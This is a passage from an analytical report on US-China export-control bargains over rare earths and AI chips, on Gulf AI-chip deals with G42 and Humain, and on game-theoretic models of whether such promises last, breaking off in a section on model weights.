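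The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. The American rate fell from 145 to 30 percent and the Chinese rate from 125 to 10 percent. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had imposed since 2 April, which the United States understood to include the rare-earth licences. The United States made no promise about export controls in the joint statement.

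A day later the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules. Over the next few weeks the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China and said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. On 30 May Trump accused China of having "totally violated" the agreement, because American companies were still waiting for rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States had undermined the deal, citing the Huawei warning, the design software and the visas.

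The text supported the American complaint more strongly, because China had promised to remove its countermeasures but still required exporters to apply for licences. The Chinese complaint depended on a natural but unwritten expectation that neither side would add restrictions during the pause.

Negotiators repaired the deal in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster, and the United States agreed to withdraw the measures it had taken since Geneva. In early July, the United States lifted the restrictions on design software that it had imposed in May. It had exchanged their removal for minerals, much as it had traded sanctions relief for China's missile pledges in the 1990s.

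Nvidia announced in July that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both connected the decision to the trade talks, which suggests that access to the chip was part of what the United States traded for magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. The payment gave the government a small financial stake in keeping the trade open, but it made the security argument for the April restriction harder to believe, because a fee does not make the chips less useful to China's army.

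China then declined much of what the United States was offering. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

### The Affiliates Rule, China's October controls and the Busan deal

On 29 September 2025, two weeks after another round of talks in Madrid, the Bureau issued what companies call the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Before the rule, a subsidiary of a listed organisation usually needed no licence unless it was listed itself. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List, a list of military end users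 or certain sanctions lists (Mondaq, 2026).

The rule adds together the shares of all listed owners, so two owners with 25 percent each would bring a firm under it. The firm then faces the strictest licence terms that apply to any of its listed owners. An exporter that knows a firm has a listed owner, but not the size of that owner's share, must find out or apply for a licence. By most estimates, the rule covered thousands more Chinese companies.

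China responded on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths, on equipment for processing them, and on some batteries and superhard materials. It also said that companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

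Instead, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. China also suspended the second clause of its 2024 minerals ban until 27 November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸商務部：暫停對美禁運鎵、鍺、銻規定延至明年一月底* (2026). The clause on military users and the April licensing rules for the seven rare earths stayed in force. The deal also included lower American tariffs and Chinese purchases of American farm goods.

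China had made the United States shelve a published regulation within about five weeks, which none of its protests over arms sales to Taiwan had achieved. It retaliated hard once it controlled something American industry could not replace, which fits the view that it had punished those sales lightly because it was too weak to risk a quarrel. But this does not refute Kastner and colleagues' explanation, because Taiwan can learn little about American support from a dispute over minerals.

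### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which combines the number of operations per second with their numerical precision. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400. In January 2026 the Bureau set conditions for the sales, including case-by-case review, testing in the United States and a cap on the quantity relative to American sales.

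Very few chips followed, as Chinese officials again discouraged purchases, partly to protect demand for domestic chips. The published terms of the Busan deal had not required the United States to make this offer. It could have served as a continuing reward for China's restraint on minerals, but threatening to withdraw a permission that China hardly uses gives the United States little leverage.

The Chinese government seems to have tolerated the rental of chips in foreign data centres more readily than chip imports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On these estimates, China stood to lose far more if the United States restricted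 rentals than if it stopped H200 exports.

### The renewals of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived for a state visit, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of ending on 10 November. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to see whether the two governments "could do a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products. By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion in goods, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026).

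An announcement by the treasury secretary does not change a regulation, and in late October the Bureau of Industry and Security had still not acted on the Affiliates Rule, which was due to return on 10 November. The Bureau filed the legal text on the afternoon of 5 November and published it on 9 November, the last day of the old suspension. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January and changes nothing else. China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls for the same two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*).

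A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access to AI chips. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, but press accounts date the release to 16 November, when the Bureau filed the text. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The rule requires a licence for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. An H200 chip provides about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals roughly 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. The Bureau counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. WilmerHale calls the limit low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule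 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It exempted data centres that run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

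On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of departing from the two presidents' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A week later the ministry nevertheless extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. On the same day a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

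The mineral extension runs from 28 November to 27 January, seventeen days longer than the other suspensions, and applies only to the second clause of the 2024 ban, according to the notice in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026). Many press reports nevertheless described it as bringing the ban into line with the rest of the truce.

| Measure | Government | Position in early December 2026 |
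|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | China | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | China | In force since December 2024 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | In force since April 2025 |
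| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | United States | In force since 19 November 2026; existing suppliers have 90 days, or until about 17 February 2027 |

Trade remains restricted even where measures are suspended. Exporters of gallium still need an ordinary Chinese licence, which officials can delay or refuse. 世界新聞網's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, who pointed out that the suspension does not cover dysprosium and terbium, the heavy rare earths used in high-performance magnets for weapons.

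### Was the November rule a breach?

China's case rests on the access its companies had when Trump and Xi made the deal in October 2025. They could then rent advanced American chips in Malaysia, apparently without breaking American rules, and a year later the United States began to take that access away. The new chip rule also resembles the Affiliates Rule, which the United States had agreed to suspend. Both restrict a firm because of who owns it, and the chip rule applies to any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese, whether or not that parent is on an American list. It covers only advanced chips, but those may be the American goods that matter most to an AI company. Suspending a restriction means little if the government can then write another that reaches many of the same firms.

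The American case is that the truce never covered chip controls. The United States agreed to suspend a named rule, and it renewed that suspension a week before issuing the new rule on chips. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies had existed since 2022, and the Busan truce left them in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new rule a "logical extension of existing controls" and says it is meant to stop companies from circumventing them. On this reading, China had only benefited from a gap in the rules that the United States had never promised to leave open.

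The weakest part of the American case is the claim that the rule merely enforces old law, because the Bureau had earlier advised the opposite. WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed that power. Congress has not passed the bill. Parts of the rule are also new. For example, a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for chips it could have imported freely in October.

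Closing a loophole can break a bargain even when it is lawful, however, so China's case depends on whether the two presidents agreed to add no new export controls, rather than on American law. China has little evidence that they did. Neither government's published account of Busan includes a general promise of this kind. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's protest, in which the spokesman referred to "common understandings" but did not identify any.

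China's reaction to an earlier American measure is also evidence against a standstill on new chip controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip industry. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry objected to the abuse of export controls but mentioned neither a consensus between the leaders nor countermeasures. If Xi had obtained a clear promise against new chip controls, the ministry would probably have invoked it. But China may have considered the June measure too minor to risk a dispute.

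The United States kept its published promise as worded, but its record is less favourable when judged by the effect on China's capability. China received few H200s and now risks losing a much larger supply of rented computing power. It can reasonably complain that the truce has become a worse deal, even though it cannot identify a term that the United States has broken.

On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain walking and wheeled robots, and of their main components and software, will need licences from 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report. If the truce includes a general standstill, this new control violates it too, unless China can justify it as a response to the chip rule.

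### What holds the truce together

Both governments can take back most of what they have given, because they suspended their rules rather than repealing them. Either could restore its controls within days. If one side cheats this month, the other can withhold next month's benefit, which the United States could not do in its 1995 bargain with Russia.

The short terms make this threat stronger. In the repeated game, a supplier with a sale worth 9.5 a year and a concession worth 10 broke its promise because the concession continued for a year after the breach. If the counterpart reviews the bargain every two months, the concession continues for only a sixth of a year. The condition dⁿ·b ≥ s becomes 0.9^(1/6) × 10 ≥ 9.5. The left side is about 9.8, so the supplier keeps its promise.

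Expiry dates also allow each government to retaliate without announcing a new escalation. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the Affiliates Rule returns automatically unless the Bureau acts again. China could likewise have retaliated for the chip rule in November by letting the minerals ban resume. But a quarrel or administrative delay can also end the truce by default, and in November the Bureau left itself at most one working week to act.

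China's hold over the United States can be measured by its share of world production. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). For magnets, the bottleneck is processing. Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which draws on figures from ING bank and the International Energy Agency, puts China's share at about 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths, but 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of magnet production.

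The United States can restrict chips, design software and aircraft parts, but it lost its fastest way to impose tariffs in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down those Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration is rebuilding the tariff threat through investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which take months. On 25 November it proposed a 20 percent tariff on a large share of Chinese goods, which could rise to 40 percent if talks fail, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*. The tariff could not take effect before February or March 2027. Export controls are therefore the quickest serious threat the United States has left, which gives it a reason to keep some in reserve.

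China had further reasons not to retaliate in November. The data centres that serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to obtain licences, and the Bureau will consider applications case by case. China cannot know how much damage the rule will do until it sees how many applications the Bureau refuses. Xi also wants stable foreign relations before a major Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was separating the chip dispute from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch".

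China's restraint may also reflect confidence in Trump himself. On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, a strong advocate of chip sales to China, as chief executive after Trump had lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China might have announced the minerals extension early to send Trump a message, although Bloomberg found no evidence connecting the announcement to Huang's return. If China is relying mainly on Trump's personal views, the truce could fail when he changes his mind or leaves office.

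### Divided agencies and Congress

The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule and wrote its text. WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. Politico, as cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, reported that Bessent had pushed it through. Bessent also negotiates the truce with He Lifeng, so the rule cannot be solely the work of officials who oppose the talks. He may have wanted a new restriction to bargain with in January, or he may equally have been responding to Congress.

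Divisions in Washington make American promises less reliable, but they can also make a breach less damaging. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. A government that blames one department for a breach can keep dealing with the president. That becomes harder each time another department acts, and a rule the president leaves in place eventually counts as his own decision.

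Trump can suspend the Affiliates Rule without Congress, so Congress did not have to approve the truce and has little reason to defend it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Morrison Foerster notes that observers expect intense congressional oversight of the administration's record on chip diversion. If the AI Overwatch Act became law, it might make American restrictions more durable, but it would make the truce less durable, because the president's concession in the truce is to relax those restrictions.

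### Unwritten terms and slow licences

The two governments published separate accounts of the Busan deal. The White House claimed in November 2025 that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, amounting to the "de facto removal" of controls it had imposed since 2023. China announced only that it would suspend particular measures. The Chinese account lets officials review each application as before, so a slow licence would breach the deal only under the American account.

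This disagreement led to new accusations in 2026. In a call with He on 6 November, Bessent demanded that China fully carry out its Busan promises at once and complained about both rare earths and farm purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026). The Taiwanese site also cites a think-tank analysis that found Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were 75 percent lower a year after the deal. If that figure is right, the truce has helped American buyers far less than the official suspensions suggest.

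The American share of China's magnet exports is also low, though less dramatically so. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes from January to August 2026, but only 9.6 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. The record total makes a general shortage in China an unlikely explanation. Chinese officials may have held back licences for American buyers, but American companies may also have ordered fewer magnets or bought finished parts from factories in other countries. Trade statistics cannot separate these causes, and only China's government knows how many applications it has refused.

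This makes compliance uneven, which the single-supplier game does not capture. China could read the American chip rule on the day it appeared and protest the next day, but the United States has spent a year arguing about whether China is obstructing exports or merely processing them slowly. Because the United States needs a long time to be sure of a breach, its threat is weaker against this kind of cheating than against an open ban.

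### Stockpiles, new mines and Chinese chips

Each side can use the truce to reduce its dependence on the other. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither government has done anything to reassure the other and that both are preparing for the next round. This creates a commitment problem. If the United States will need fewer Chinese magnets in five years, China's threat to withhold them will lose force, so China has a reason to use it sooner. The United States has the same incentive with its chips, because Chinese firms are learning to make better ones.

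Whether the truce lasts depends largely on how quickly new suppliers appear. Starting on 1 January 2027, an executive order of July 2026 bars the Pentagon from routinely waiving a ban on Chinese rare earths, magnets and tungsten. But Pentagon officials have privately told large contractors that waivers will still be available in urgent cases, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon's suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines, some of them needed for the war with Iran, using only domestic and allied materials. The White House had refused the Pentagon's request for softer language in the draft order.

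Three American companies have announced magnet factories with a capacity of 10,000 tonnes each. Trump said in November that the United States would match China's rare-earth production within ten months. But the International Energy Agency estimates that even in 2035, all the magnet projects announced outside China would meet well under 20 percent of demand outside China. Stockpiles could cover a short interruption, but contractors cannot easily build them while China issues licences slowly and bans sales for military use.

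China's progress is harder to judge. Its government discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200, accepting less computing power in the short run to build a market for domestic chips. But rented and smuggled chips were forecast to supply almost two-fifths of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, which suggests that its own industry was not expected to meet demand by then. If the Bureau enforces the November rule strictly, Chinese companies will have to buy more domestic chips, and the United States will have less to offer in later bargains.

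Neither country is likely to end its dependence before the next deadlines. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Florida on 14 and 15 December, when they may also discuss the delayed arms package for Taiwan. The Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 controls will return less than four weeks later unless both governments act again.

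## AI chips for the Gulf states in exchange for limits on ties with China

In the trade truce, the United States and China can each restore their own controls if the other cheats. The United States has less protection in its bargains with the Gulf states, because it ships AI chips first and then relies on the buyer's promise to keep them from Chinese companies.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

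G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In November 2023 the New York Times reported American concerns about G42's ties to China, including to Huawei, which had supplied it with servers. Weeks later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." He said G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023).

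Part of the reward came from Microsoft, which announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and that G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft and G42, both private companies, also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in consultation with both governments. Neither government is a party to it. The agreement covers security, export controls, technology transfer and checks on customers' identities. If G42 broke it, Microsoft would presumably have a claim under the contract, while the US government would have to respond through export licences.

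G42 appears to have removed its Chinese hardware. Its representatives told American researchers who visited in late 2024 that it had scrapped equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. One of them admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment, though Microsoft had a commercial interest in the deal going ahead.

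The promise about investments looks weaker. G42 said it had given up its stakes in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The Emirati state therefore apparently still held the investments, even though G42 had done what it promised.

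The UAE has never offered to cut all its ties with China. One senior official told the CSIS researchers that decoupling had to happen "in that isolated part of our economy". In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei that included data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. China did not publicly object to the removal of its equipment, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. The CSIS researchers suspect a quiet understanding between the two governments. China may also have seen that it was losing little, since its non-oil trade with the UAE was worth $82 billion in 2023.

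### The agreements and licences of 2025

During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026) describes its core as Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American partners. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*.

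The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. These sums also cover industries such as energy and aviation, and both countries want American military protection as well as chips. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the money is a payment for computing power.

The licences lagged behind the announcements. American officials reportedly stalled the Emirati chip deal in July 2025, according to ocpl's *United Arab Emirates*. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*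 (2025).

| Date of approval | Who receives the chips | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Licences with security conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licences with updated safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
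| July 2026 | Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies, in the UAE | No limit stated | No licence needed; G42's and Core42's exemption expires in April 2027 |

The A100 is an older and much weaker chip than the GB300, so the rows cannot be added together. The November approvals were small compared with the buyers' plans. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of its annual share under the preliminary agreement, and Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000.

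The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* promises to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis" but does not list the requirements or mention China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) favours the sales and urges the government to publish the requirements.

### Deliveries and compliance in 2026

Chips were reaching Saudi Arabia by February 2026, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. On 8 May, a year after the preliminary agreement, the Emirati ambassador in Washington announced that the UAE had received a first batch. He presumably meant chips for the new projects, since Microsoft had been running chips there for some time. He added, "We are not hedging," according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

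In July the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further and exempted several buyers in the UAE from licensing. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran as well as its export controls. The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on an approved list, so G42 needs a licence to pass its chips to another Emirati company unless that company is also approved. American bans on particular uses and users still apply.

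Outsiders can more easily confirm that chips arrived than check how companies use them. The Bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards. The CSIS researchers toured one G42 data centre and found no reason to dispute the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial practice, but they doubted that commercial security would be enough against a determined state.

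In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence from 2022 suggested G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that the allegation should slow AI exports to the Gulf. The alleged transfer happened before G42 made its promises, so it would not have broken them. But if the intelligence was right, the episode would show that technical knowledge can leave a company without any visible shipment, and that the public may not hear of it for years.

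### The recipient's temptation once the chips are installed

Suppose the United States ships one batch of chips a year for five years, and each batch is worth 10 more to the recipient than its price. The recipient could also secretly rent computing power to forbidden customers, which would earn it another 1 a year from each batch for the batch's five-year working life. If the United States finds out, it cancels the remaining batches but cannot take back the chips it has delivered.

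A recipient that cheats after the first batch gains 5 and loses 40. When the last batch arrives, the five batches have between one and five years of working life left, so the recipient can gain up to 15 by cheating and has no further deliveries to lose. It therefore does best to comply until everything has arrived. If the United States foresees this, it may refuse to send the fifth batch, but then the fourth becomes the last and the same problem arises a year earlier. If it applies the same reasoning to every earlier batch, the United States ships nothing, even though both sides would prefer a deal that held.

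Delivery in batches therefore works only if neither side knows which batch is the last. New generations of chips help because they give the recipient reason to expect more batches. If it expects a new one every year indefinitely, cheating risks a yearly benefit of 10 to earn at most 5 from the five batches it has running. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the repeated game, next year's batch is worth 9 today, so the recipient keeps its promise. It would do so even if the United States needed about six years to discover the cheating.

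These values are invented, and Chinese customers might offer far more. Every restriction that cuts off their access to computing power elsewhere, such as the chip rule of November 2026, raises the price they would pay for it in the Gulf.

The building plans should extend the bargain over several years. Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that Xiao expected to install the first 200 megawatts and then add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter. At that pace, the rest of the campus would take between two and a half and six years. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain's October 2026 plan begins with part of a total of about 27,000 processors and leaves large-scale deployment until mid-2027, when Humain expects Nvidia's next generation. Both companies would have a lot to lose if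 they cheated before then.

Spare parts and software give the United States weaker leverage. Chips fail and need replacing, and new AI models often run best on the chipmaker's latest software. But unless the chips have built-in controls, a data centre can keep running its old software without the chipmaker's permission. A cut-off would therefore reduce its capacity only gradually.

### American companies as operators

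Having an American company operate the chips makes restrictions easier to enforce than controlling spare parts does. If Microsoft runs a data centre, it chooses the customers, can see how much computing power each one uses and can cut a customer off the same day. It is also subject to American law and has far more to lose than one contract. The Emirati government could seize the building, but that would be obvious and would end further deliveries.

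American policy has broadly followed this logic. The early licences went to Microsoft, and G42 would receive only a fifth of the chips under the preliminary agreement. Under the July rule, the exemption has no expiry date for Microsoft and the other seven American companies, but G42 and Core42 will lose it on 6 April 2027 unless they win new approval or "become U.S. companies".

However, American operators can have a financial interest in not finding violations. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, so a finding that its main local partner had cheated would threaten its own business. A forbidden customer can also rent computing power through a front company, so the operator may believe in good faith that it is serving someone else.

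### The supplier's temptation once the recipient has paid

G42 cannot recover the equipment it scrapped, and a data centre designed for Nvidia's chips is worth much less without them. Economists call the resulting danger a hold-up problem. Once one side has made an investment that is useful only within the relationship, the other can demand better terms.

The requirement that G42 become an American company is a plausible example. It appeared more than two years after G42 agreed to drop Huawei. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts had never seen such language and did not know whether G42 could simply incorporate in the United States or would have to sell a majority stake. They also disagreed about whether Washington wanted a way out if technology leaked to China, leverage in the investment talks, or a share in a valuable company.

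Requiring G42 to become an American company would make its promises somewhat more credible, because American authorities could enforce them directly. But G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want control over their own data, and American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold abroad. If G42 became American, it could lose the customers for whom it wanted the chips.

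The threat is limited. If the exemption lapses, G42 will keep the chips it has already received, and exporters will again need licences to supply it, as they did in November 2025. The United States could then extract concessions by delaying each new batch.

The UAE has protected itself mainly by paying in instalments. It can slow its investments if the United States stops granting licences, much as the United States can slow chip deliveries. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which have their own reasons to lobby for deliveries. The United States also wants to keep its military bases in the country. The war with Iran has made those bases more important, but the leverage they give the UAE may not last beyond the war.

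Congress could still change the terms, because the agreements between governments do not prevent it from tightening the law. In November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence policy act, and Gulf governments worried that Washington would become slower to approve exports. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Fortune that the existing deals rested on those agreements and should survive.

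A future president may also have less reason to honour the bargain. The report by Senate Banking Democrats, a partisan document, cites press accounts that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. It lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and suggests a "pay to play" scheme. The sequence does not prove an exchange, since the administration also had strategic and commercial reasons to sell. But if private benefits influenced the approvals, a successor who received none would value the bargain less. Suspicion alone might also make a successor want to cancel it.

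### Would the Gulf buy Chinese chips instead?

Critics of the sales worry most about remote access. A chip can stay in Abu Dhabi and pass every physical inspection while training a model for a customer in China. The CSIS researchers add that American companies may store model weights in these data centres, where spies could copy them. The Senate Democrats object that G42 has announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" for handling American chips, which lets it help define the standards it has to meet.

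Supporters reply that if Washington refused to sell the chips, the Gulf states would build with Chinese equipment and the United States would have no influence over how they used it. CSIS describes the UAE as a "swing state" that the United States can draw away from China by offering better technology with conditions attached. The Middle East Institute argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States needs Gulf energy and money to build more of it than China.

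G42's history partly supports the argument for the deal, since the company bought from Huawei and stopped when it wanted American chips. But that choice also shows how much it preferred the American product. CSIS judged that China could not match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale, and Chinese companies have been renting American chips abroad because they lack enough good ones at home. For now, if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would probably have fewer and weaker chips rather than a Chinese equivalent. The United States can therefore insist on strict conditions without losing the customer. Its position will weaken if Huawei learns to produce competitive chips in large numbers, which could happen within the working life of the data centres now under construction.

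The CSIS researchers recommended supporting projects led by Microsoft while remaining cautious about the UAE's wider ambitions. That approach would have kept most of the benefit of removing Huawei at a lower risk of diversion. The July 2026 exemption removed part of this protection by letting G42 import chips for its own use without a licence for each shipment, but it expires after nine months, when Washington can review the decision.

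## Model weights, and ways to make promises about weights and chips last

An inspector can check whether G42 still has its American chips by visiting the data centre and counting them. Counting doesn't work for model weights, because a company that sends the file to someone else still has its own copy. A promise to withhold weights is therefore harder to check than a promise to withhold chips, and nobody can reverse a breach.

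None of the sources discussed here describes a bargain in which one state promised another that it would withhold model weights in return for a concession, though one may exist in secret. The nearest example is the private agreement between Microsoft and G42. Any estimate of how long such a promise would last has to rest on theory and comparison with other goods.

### Fighter aircraft, chips and weights

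| | Fighter aircraft | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | About $40 million (Taiwan's F-16s, 1992) | About $29,000 (Nvidia GB300, 2025) | Almost nothing |
| Continued supply | Spare parts, training and maintenance | Some replacements and software updates | None, but running the model takes chips |
| Visibility of a transfer | High | Moderate: officials can count shipments, but smugglers can hide chips | Very low |
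| Recall after delivery | No, but the fleet decays without parts | No, unless the chip contains a lock | No |
| Useful life | Decades | Several years | Often months |

The two prices are averages from the 1992 sale to Taiwan and the 2025 approvals for the Gulf.

Model weights are easy to copy, so many more people can break a promise not to pass them on. A country that buys 40 fighter jets can't turn them into 80, but anyone who holds a set of weights can copy it for the whole world. A government that lets an ally have the weights must trust that ally, every company the ally shares them with, and the security of all their computers.

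Weights need no maintenance, so a recipient also becomes independent of the supplier at once. But serving many users with a large model takes many chips, so a restriction on chips limits what a recipient can do with weights it was not supposed to get. The limit matters less for uses that need little computing power, such as a small team searching an enemy's software for flaws.

Only their short useful life makes weights easier to restrict than aircraft.

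### A breach that happens only once

In the repeated game, a supplier that breaks its promise gains from new sales every year. But a recipient needs only one copy of a model's weights, so let G be the supplier's total gain from releasing them, including payment and goodwill, and suppose it all arrives at once. As before, the counterpart discovers the breach and stops its yearly concession b one year later.

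Breaking the promise is then worth b + G, and keeping it is worth b/(1 − d). The supplier keeps the promise if

d·b/(1 − d) ≥ G

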